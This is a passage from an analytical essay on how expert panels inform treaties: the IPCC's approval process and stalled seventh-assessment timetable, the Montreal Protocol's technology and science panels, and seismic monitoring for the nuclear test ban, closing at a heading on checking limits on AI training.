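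Other authors took the argument to the journal *Science* that July. David Victor and two colleagues, who had worked on the figures, complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review, as quoted in Pidcock (2014), *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. Navroz Dubash and two others who had worked on the mitigation report wanted to keep approval because it sets IPCC reports apart from any other technical report. They thought the IPCC should face up to the politics of how it presents data. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, denied that the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. But in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a release from his own research institute in Potsdam, he also warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not get assessments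 of climate policy into the approved summaries.

The objectors were right that any way of grouping countries has political consequences. But ministers got a section on emissions trends that didn't show which countries the emissions came from. Even a German proposal to state that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry failed. The practical damage was probably small, because the figures stayed in the full report and its Technical Summary, which governments accept but do not edit, and negotiators already knew them. The deletions also didn't preserve the old division of duties for long, since the Paris Agreement called for every country to submit a plan to limit its emissions.

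### What approval commits governments to

The IPCC's leaders defend approval by arguing that a government cannot easily disown a text it has agreed to word by word. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. Diplomats generally expect nobody to reopen an approved finding during the climate negotiations. The special report on 1.5 °C of warming is a good test of this, because several governments disliked it and its later history is easy to follow.

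Climate negotiators don't routinely put questions to the IPCC the way the ozone treaty's parties do with their own panels, but they did in Paris in December 2015. Small island states had long argued that 2 °C of warming would be too much for them. The Paris Agreement set a goal of staying well below 2 °C and trying to stay within 1.5 °C, and the accompanying decision invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and the emissions paths that would lead there.

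Governments approved the summary of *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* found that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. To stay within 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

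The United States did not block approval, but it had a statement recorded that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused, and would only "note" it. According to De Pryck, they worried that others would use it to demand stronger action. The conference's final decision welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use it. The following June, governments closed the agenda item without endorsing the findings.

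Governments argued in Katowice about a report they had approved, so approval did not bind them in the way Pachauri suggested. Even so, governments used its figures. Within days of the report's release, the British government asked its statutory climate advisers to reconsider the country's target in light of it. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that law in June 2019. In Glasgow in 2021, all the parties to the Paris Agreement used the report's figures when they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and to net zero around mid-century. In 2023 the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, used updated figures from the IPCC's sixth assessment. In 2025 the International Court of Justice relied on IPCC reports as the best available science in its advisory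 opinion on states' climate obligations.

This is the strongest kind of policy uptake, but it is less clear how much of it approval can explain. By Glasgow, the United States had a new president, and the school strikes and the small island states had kept up the pressure in between. But Saudi Arabia and Russia also accepted the figures, and it must have been harder to object to numbers that their own delegates had approved line by line. The Glasgow text did not bind any country to make the 45% cut, and global emissions have continued to rise.

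### Holding up the seventh assessment

The current dispute is about when the IPCC should finish the reports of its seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement requires a global stocktake every five years, and the second will end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. When the first ended in 2023, governments invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the next one. Many of them therefore want all three working group reports by COP33.

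According to Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours the 2028 dates, adopting a timetable is usually a formality. This time, six meetings in a row have failed to agree on one. At the first, in Istanbul in January 2024, most governments supported the 2028 dates but a few blocked them. Meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok also ended without agreement. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks. Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026) reports that Skea called the outcome a "profound disappointment".

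Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among the countries resisting the earlier dates, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports their arguments at length. India wants scientists in developing countries to have time to take part properly, and Kenya wants developing countries adequately represented. Russia wants more time for authors and reviewers. Saudi Arabia complained that reviews overlap and that the political priorities of a select group drive the plan.

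Their case has some merit, because the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025 and the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, less than three years later. Climate Analytics counters that the whole cycle would last about six and a half years on the proposed dates, much like the previous two. Both points are true, because a good part of the cycle had passed before the authors began work. The argument about poorer countries' capacity is weaker, because the least developed countries and the small island states, whose ministries are among the most stretched, want the reports early.

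Governments meeting in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables, all of which put the physical science report in April or May 2028. They disagree about when to deliver the impacts report, which bears on who needs money to adapt, and the mitigation report, which bears on who should cut emissions. Two of the timetables would deliver both by October 2028. A third, a compromise, would delay only the mitigation report, to February 2029. The fourth, the closest to what Saudi Arabia and India had asked for, would deliver the impacts report in April 2029 and the mitigation report in July.

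The governments had also failed to agree a budget, so the IPCC's authority to spend was due to run out at the end of the year. They met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, though Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026) describes it as partial. They postponed talks on the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC issued an upbeat press release, which Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called "misleading". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes him conceding that work could continue, though "under very difficult conditions".

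Skea had said that all three reports could appear in time only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. Unless that deadline had some slack, the countries that wanted later dates have largely got them, without having to dispute a scientific finding. The consensus rule made this easy. Delay also controls the agenda more effectively than deletion, because the figures cut in Berlin were still available in the Technical Summary, but negotiators can't consult an unfinished report.

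In 2017 the IPCC considered other ways to fit its reports to the stocktake. It could cut its cycle to five years, stretch it to ten with updates every five, or keep it at seven and write a special report for each stocktake. The group that studied these options could not agree on one. The special report looks the most practical, because the IPCC delivered its 1.5 °C report on time with less than three years' notice. But governments would have to commission it by consensus too. Climate Analytics warns that without the new assessment, the stocktake will be open to material that has not been through the IPCC's review. If the last two reports slip to 2029, ministers at COP33 will rely on IPCC assessments of impacts and mitigation from 2022.

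## The ozone treaty's panels: experts who answer the parties' questions

Members of the IPCC can delay an assessment by refusing to agree on a timetable. The parties to the ozone treaty can't do this as easily, because the treaty sets one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges them to review their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years and to convene panels of experts before each review. Between reviews, they also send the panels questions, often asking for an answer within a year. Governments choose the questions, but they don't approve the answers line by line as they do at the IPCC.

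### Controls first, proof afterwards

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage it. These gases hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Molina and Rowland reasoned that, for the same reason, CFCs would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

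For a decade this was a good theory with little direct evidence. Governments opened negotiations in 1981, and in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitoring but not to cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this drop. Some researchers blamed chlorine, and others suspected solar activity or a change in how air moved over the pole.

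Negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987 without knowing who was right. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiators never discussed the Antarctic hole. They still agreed that developed countries would halve their use of the five main CFCs by the end of the century.

Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced evidence of the cause. A NASA aircraft had flown from southern Chile into the hole during August and September, and its instruments showed ozone dropping sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole, and that ozone had also thinned over the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives. Earlier that month DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told US senators that the evidence did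 not show a need for dramatic cuts, but on 24 March it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The first controls came before scientists agreed on the cause, so scientific consensus can't explain them, but it may well explain why governments tightened them so quickly. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

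### Article 6 and the three panels

The panels get their authority from Article 6 of the protocol, which requires the parties to assess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they do. The panels then have a year to report. The first round had four panels, and a working group of governments merged their findings into a single report, which the secretariat had to send out at least eight months before the London meeting.

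The treaty has had three panels since then. The Scientific Assessment Panel brings together hundreds of atmospheric scientists, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel ("the technology panel") covers substitutes and their costs. It has about 20 members and five specialist committees, on foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and the pesticide methyl bromide.

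The parties can act on the panels' answers faster than members of most treaties could. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which governments have to ratify. Tightening the limits on a chemical already in the treaty takes only an "adjustment", which enters into force automatically. If consensus fails, the parties can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. They have never used this power. According to UNEP's record of a July 2026 meeting, an official warned delegates that a disputed committee seat might lead to the first vote in the protocol's 40 years. Still, the possibility of a vote gives a lone objector less leverage than a veto would.

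A recent example shows how the process works for a single question. The protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to switch chemicals, and donors refill it every three years. In November 2025 the parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, in decision XXXVII/6, how much the fund would need for 2027–2029. A task force published its estimate in May 2026 in the panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) and presented it in July to a working group of all the parties in Bangkok. Delegates asked for further analysis, including a higher scenario for the countries that use the least of these chemicals and three different ways of estimating costs. The Ozone Secretariat collected these requests in *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*. The parties met in Kigali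 in November and, after bargaining, settled on US$695 million, of which $335 million was carried over.

The experts supplied a range, and governments negotiated the sum. The panel's terms of reference require this division of labour. Like most assessment bodies, the panel may not recommend policy. It also may not judge the merit of any country's plans.

### Why engineers from industry have seats

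An atmospheric chemist can calculate how much a tonne of CFC damages the ozone layer, but will not know whether a factory could manage without it. The people who know usually work for companies that make or use the chemical. AI assessors have the same problem, because AI developers hold much of the best evidence.

In the 1980s, for example, electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent. Some firms found substitutes, including one made from citrus peel. Others worked out how to solder so cleanly that the boards needed no washing. A panel of academic chemists could easily have missed the second solution, because it changed how factories worked rather than which solvent they used.

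A company's engineer may use a seat on the technology panel to protect the company. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* addresses this mostly through disclosure. Governments nominate the panel's members, but members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Current government representatives cannot serve. Each year members declare their jobs, consultancies, patents and shares in anything the panel might consider. Members who withhold commercially secret information must say so and stay out of all discussion of the subject. As at the IPCC, strong opinions do not count as a conflict. If other remedies fail, three-quarters of the panel can bar a colleague from a particular piece of work. The panel agrees its reports by consensus, but they must reflect minority views.

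### Methyl bromide: a request, a recommendation and a grant

Farmers pumped methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. The gas destroys ozone. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, with exemptions for "critical" uses. To get an exemption, a government has to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market, and that growers have no alternative that is technically and economically feasible. Governments apply in January. The methyl bromide committee publishes its first recommendation around May, the parties discuss it in the summer, the committee revises it, and the parties decide at the end of the year.

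The first round went badly. Governments asked for 15,838 tonnes for 2005. The committee at first put 47 of the requests, totalling 10,514 tonnes, into a category called "noted", for cases where it could not work out why an alternative would fail but accepted the applicant's word. The parties told it to abolish the category and decide on the requests. It then recommended 44 of the 47, at least in part. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004), the committee's co-chair Jonathan Banks said applicants got the "benefit of the doubt" when the committee couldn't check their information itself.

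It recommended a total of 13,158 tonnes. The parties had failed to settle the matter at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held an extraordinary one in Montreal in March 2004, the first in the protocol's history. They granted 13,256 tonnes to 11 countries. The small difference seems to come from Spain, which persuaded the others to raise its strawberry allowance after the committee had declined to revise its figure.

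Most of the argument was about the United States. It had already cut production to 30% of its 1991 level but asked for 39% (Congressional Research Service, 2004), so the phase-out would have begun with an increase in production. The United States and the European Union eventually agreed on one limit for use and a lower one, 30% of the 1991 level, for new production. Growers had to cover the difference from stockpiles. The United States also wanted exemptions lasting several years, but the parties allowed only one year at a time. The technology panel had warned that longer exemptions might discourage the development of alternatives.

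Applicants put pressure on the committee during the meeting. The California Strawberry Commission asked the parties to change its allowance, and the US delegation invited the committee to comment. The committee appeared to suggest flexibility, but when the Europeans objected, it denied this and said delegates had misunderstood. Nine governments, including the United States, Australia and Canada, worried instead that the committee might become too strict, because it had announced that it meant to change the standard it applied to requests. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) records their statement that only the parties had the authority to do that.

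Developing countries complained instead that farmers in those that had given up the gas early now had to compete with growers in rich countries who could still use it. Developing countries also held only about 30% of the committee's seats, against a target of half. The parties set up a review of the committee's membership, conflict-of-interest forms and criteria.

Requests shrank after that, and the process may have improved. Governments had sought 18,700 tonnes for 2005, including later applications. The only request for 2025 was Canada's, for 2.85 tonnes to fumigate a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The committee recommended the full amount and the parties granted it. Two years earlier Canada had asked for 5.017 tonnes and received 4.65. It has promised not to apply for 2026. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which grants the 2025 request, the parties describe the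 committee's reports as "science-based, independent and robust" and say that all parties should strive to respect them.

The fall in requests overstates the fall in use, partly because the treaty exempts fumigation of goods in quarantine and before shipment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) estimates that countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes in stocks they don't have to report, so some growers may also be using old supplies rather than alternatives. Even so, stockpiles alone can't easily explain a fall from thousands of tonnes to fewer than three.

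### Parson and Litfin on what moved the parties

Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives most of the credit for the tightening of ozone controls after 1987 to the technology assessments. Parson argues that before the treaty, governments had no reliable estimate of how quickly industry could give up CFCs, because the companies that knew had an incentive to be pessimistic. The 1987 cuts changed this by forcing companies that used CFCs to find alternatives, so they sent good engineers to the panel, where they could also learn what others had found. The pooled estimates were more optimistic than industry's public statements. Governments tightened the controls to match, which made companies search harder, and the next assessment found that further cuts were possible.

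The phase-out dates the parties chose roughly matched what the technical panel had judged feasible. In 1989 the panel judged that the world could cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by that year. In 1991 the panel thought developed countries could virtually eliminate them between 1995 and 1997, and in 1992 the parties chose 1996.

But governments began backing an end to CFC use before the panels had finished their first reports. By March 1989 both the European Community and the United States had backed ending it by 2000, and that May more than 80 countries endorsed the goal in Helsinki. Early in 1992 scientists measured alarming levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and within weeks the United States had brought forward its own deadline. The atmospheric science probably made governments want to move faster, and the technology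 panel made them confident that they could. Parson's argument is most convincing on the details, such as which uses could end when, and on chemicals that got much less public attention than CFCs.

Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) is mainly about the first agreement. It disputes Peter Haas's view that the ozone treaty was another success for an epistemic community. Litfin argues that in 1986 and 1987 the delegations worked from much the same scientific assessment but drew opposite conclusions. The United States wanted near-elimination, while the European Community wanted little more than a limit on production. For Litfin, the way people framed the science therefore mattered more than agreement about it.

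Much of the framing came from people Litfin calls knowledge brokers, such as officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who understood the research and translated it for negotiators. They asked how much chlorine would build up rather than how much ozone would disappear, which depended on disputed models. CFCs last for many decades in the atmosphere, so chlorine would keep rising even if emissions stayed level. To stop the rise, the world would have to cut emissions of the main CFCs by about 85%. Negotiators could follow this argument without a model of ozone chemistry, and it made a freeze look inadequate. Litfin also thinks the Antarctic ozone hole mattered even though negotiators had officially set it aside. They had all heard about it, and it made acting before there was proof seem sensible.

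This explanation fits the order of events better than any that relies on settled science, but it is harder to test because nobody can rerun the talks with the old framing. It also doesn't explain the size of the cut, 50%, which is about where one would expect two sides to finish if one wanted 95% and the other started from a freeze.

### CFC-11 and emissions the panels were not asked about

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, apart from small exempted uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that some production was continuing. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. The best explanation was that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and the measurements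 pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked for the source. That July it published interviews with Chinese foam makers, most of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In Quito that November, the parties formally asked the science panel to report on the emissions and the technology panel to report on possible sources. The technology panel concluded that old refrigerators and leaking foam could not explain the rise, and that someone had probably resumed production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

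This was a success for the treaty, but the panels had little to do with finding the emissions or their source. Montzka's team found the emissions through routine monitoring that no meeting of the parties had ordered, and outsiders identified the country. The technology panel could explain what kind of activity would produce such emissions, but its rules bar it from judging a government's enforcement. Experts who work on request need others who monitor without being asked, because governments can't ask about a breach that nobody has noticed, and the government responsible has no reason to raise it.

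The monitoring also has gaps. The stations Rigby's team used covered only part of China, so the team could not locate a large share of the increase. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. The parties also considered another mismatch, in which countries report lower emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than scientists observe. They encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis.

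### Was ozone simply easy?

Sceptics argue that the panels had an easy subject and that the treaty would have succeeded with almost any expert arrangement. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest could expect to sell the replacements. The costs were modest, and the benefits, including fewer skin cancers, went to voters in the countries that had to act first.

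Much of this is right. DuPont's decision in March 1988 to phase out CFCs probably did more to end their production than any single panel report, and it came before the technology panel existed. But it was less obvious then that the substitutes would be cheap. In 1987 companies were warning of high costs and long delays for refrigeration, foams and solvents. The engineers on the panel found, use by use, that much of the change would cost less than industry had said, and they passed the solutions on to companies that had not found them.

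Methyl bromide is a better test because its users were farmers, and there were many of them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed in 2004 that the chemical industry had changed far more readily than agriculture, which is more scattered and often more vocal. The panel's methods worked for methyl bromide too, but the last applicant did not stop applying until some twenty years after the original deadline.

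Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are harder in another way. They replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, and demand for them grows with demand for air conditioning. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. One year's fall is little evidence, and many of the same companies are involved, so this does not show that the method would work in an unrelated industry.

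The engineers' success with CFCs depended on a political decision made before the panels existed, when governments committed to cuts in 1987. Companies that expected a ban had a reason to tell the engineers what they knew. In the early 1980s, when no ban was in prospect, DuPont had let its research on substitutes lapse. With HFCs, by contrast, the parties asked the technology panel about alternatives, and about the effect of switching at different dates, before they agreed to cuts in 2016. By then, though, companies had seen the treaty phase out CFCs and probably expected limits on HFCs too.

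## The nuclear test ban: technical experts inside the negotiation

The ozone treaty's engineers could plan the end of CFCs because governments had already agreed to cut them. On nuclear testing, the United States insisted that the technical work come first. By the mid-1950s, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had frightened people around the world. The Soviet Union wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing and arrange the checks afterwards, but President Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to establish first that they could detect secret tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave way in May 1958. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July.

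### Seven weeks in Geneva

Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced colleagues from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The United States sent a test ban opponent, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said they would need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

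The two sides soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the sea from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were harder to identify because they produce seismic waves much like an earthquake's. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, should first move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. One clear downward first movement would therefore rule out a bomb. But background noise can hide the first movement from a small event. The experts decided that at least five well-placed stations needed a clear reading. The smaller the explosion they wanted to recognise, the closer together the stations had to be.

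The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion it had to detect. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The Soviets proposed about 100 posts, backed up by existing earthquake stations. Western scientists replied that a cheating government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires at its own stations. Two young American physicists calculated that recognising 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British team, suggested a system designed for five kilotons, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The Soviets thought 130 posts would be enough, but they accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended.

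The Soviets made other concessions too. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA describes how they resisted the use of aircraft to collect debris for weeks, presumably because they feared spying. They finally agreed to flights over their territory in their own planes with foreign observers aboard.

The experts reported on 21 August that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible. It would identify about 90% of earthquakes with the strength of a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts could not agree on who would send the inspectors. The West wanted any suspicious event to trigger a visit, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with every member having a veto.

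The report quickly changed the US position. Eisenhower welcomed it the next day and offered to negotiate a treaty based on it. Talks began on 31 October, and the nuclear powers soon stopped testing while they negotiated.

### How the finding came apart

The experts had extrapolated from a single underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958, just before the talks began, the United States set off several more. Their seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as seismologists had expected from Rainier, and the first ground movement was harder to see. American officials met on 30 December to consider the results. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a working group's conclusion that what the experts had said about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The group admitted that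 its data were inadequate, but the officials agreed that the United States had to reopen the question.

The change mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a five-kiloton bomb makes a weaker signal than expected, many more earthquakes resemble it. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from such a bomb, which was more than inspectors could have visited.

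A second difficulty arose when physicists at the RAND Corporation worked out how to hide an explosion, a technique called decoupling. In a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex without breaking, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of as much as 300. Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. Late in 1959 both governments sent scientists to another technical meeting, where they argued over how to calculate an explosion's magnitude on the scale seismologists use for earthquakes. The Soviets left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans included these readings and accused the Soviets of distorting the statistics. By the American formula, a one-kiloton explosion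 had a magnitude of 3.65, and about 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least that large. By the Soviet formula, the magnitude was 4.2, and the final Soviet count of earthquakes was 3,000.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but found no evidence that either side disbelieved its own arguments. Hans Bethe, though a leading American supporter of a test ban, helped present the decoupling theory because he thought it was right. The evidence was so limited that honest people could interpret it in their own government's favour.

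Later measurements put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at about 3.9, between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the figure was about 4.45, so a secret test there would have been easier to detect than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports these figures and a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions. Both send waves through the Earth's interior and slower waves along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion have equally strong P-waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Seismologists worked this out from about 1963, and by the early 1970s they knew they would confuse almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China with a five-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated 100 to 500 a year.

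The test moratorium ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about inspections, with President Kennedy asking for eight to ten a year and Khrushchev offering two or three. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and included no monitoring system. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

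Better estimates might not have saved the full ban. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed it from the start, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve it. But the pessimistic estimates gave opponents their best argument. Richards and Zavales think the underlying mistake was to ask scientists whether the monitoring was good enough, because that was a question of risk management and so for governments to decide.

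### The Group of Scientific Experts

The failure did lead to funding for seismology. The United States wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without a treaty, and by 1970 it had spent about $450 million on detection research. It set up 125 standard stations around the world. Seismologists from several countries met occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one such meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian expert who was there. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

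The group's mandate was only to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and the centres to process it. Governments did not ask it whether the network would be good enough for a test ban, the question that had split the scientists in 1959. The group also avoided the other contentious issue, acknowledging in its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it had not yet addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes. American and Soviet scientists kept working together in the group through the worst years of the early 1980s, when there were no test ban negotiations to support.

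The group spent much of its time on trials. In a 1984 trial, stations sent in brief measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, mostly over the telex links of the world's weather services. Scientists need the full recordings to analyse a doubtful event properly, and in 1986 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed exchanging those too.

The second trial did this on a large scale. For 42 days in spring 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries sent data to four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, each of which drew up a list of seismic events. The trial had several problems. All four centres reported only about 40% of the events on the final lists. More than half of the wave arrivals that stations reported matched no event, about a fifth of the reports came in late, and half the stations were in or near Europe.

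Faults like these don't show up in a design on paper, and the group could fix them without embarrassing any government. The group used a single centre, near Washington, for the third trial, which began on 1 January 1995 and eventually involved more than 50 countries.

### From trial to treaty

Negotiations on a complete ban started in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. Under the negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the diplomats were to take the group's work into account. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the diplomats "drew heavily" on it. All three are Norwegian seismologists who worked on the system, so they have a stake in the claim, but the station numbers independently support it. The group had planned its third trial around 58 main stations and 93 auxiliary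 ones, and the treaty provides for 50 and 120. North and Stead record in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the trial ran until February 2000, when a data centre in Vienna took over its work. The treaty's monitoring therefore began with a working system and many of the people who had built it.

The treaty's 170 seismic stations happen to match the upper figure from 1958. Another 151 stations detect sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gas, and 16 laboratories analyse samples. Of these 337 facilities, 303 had passed certification by November 2021.

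The network performs far better than the one the 1958 experts imagined. Richards and Zavales cite a prediction that such a network would detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. Under the later formulas, magnitude 3.5 corresponds to a few hundred tonnes of TNT in Nevada and about 50 tonnes at the old Soviet site, although those formulas are based mostly on larger explosions. The network has detected all six North Korean tests. The first, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton, and more than 20 stations detected it when the network was little more than half built.

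The monitoring network has limits. In May 1998 India announced two very small explosions for which seismologists could find no signal. Seismic waves also cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. The network must detect radioactive gas to confirm that, and it found none after North Korea's 2009 test.

Under the treaty, the Vienna organisation distributes data and analysis, but each state decides for itself whether another has cheated. This protects the technical staff from quarrels like the one that broke up the 1959 meeting. It also favours states with their own seismologists, though any member can check a great power's accusation against data that power does not control.

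### Thirty years without entry into force

The negotiations in Geneva ended in August 1996 without consensus because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The nine states include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.

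Better seismology could not remove most of these obstacles. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, verification was only one of the issues, according to Corden, a former American arms control official. Senators also had to believe that US warheads would stay reliable without tests. India had objected partly because the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm.

Because the treaty is still not in force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, the issue that caused most trouble in 1958. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems also threaten the monitoring. Even so, most states behave as though the ban applied. The doctors' disarmament movement IPPNW wrote in *30 years later* (September 2026) that every signatory was complying.

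The Group of Scientific Experts therefore deserves part of the credit for the test ban. It did not bring about the political opening of the early 1990s, but it let diplomats finish a complicated treaty in about two and a half years, because they did not have to design a monitoring system from scratch or argue about whether one could work. The great powers had good seismic networks of their own by then and might have agreed a ban without an international network, as they did in 1963, but other states would have had to take the great powers' word for who had cheated.

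### Checking limits on AI training

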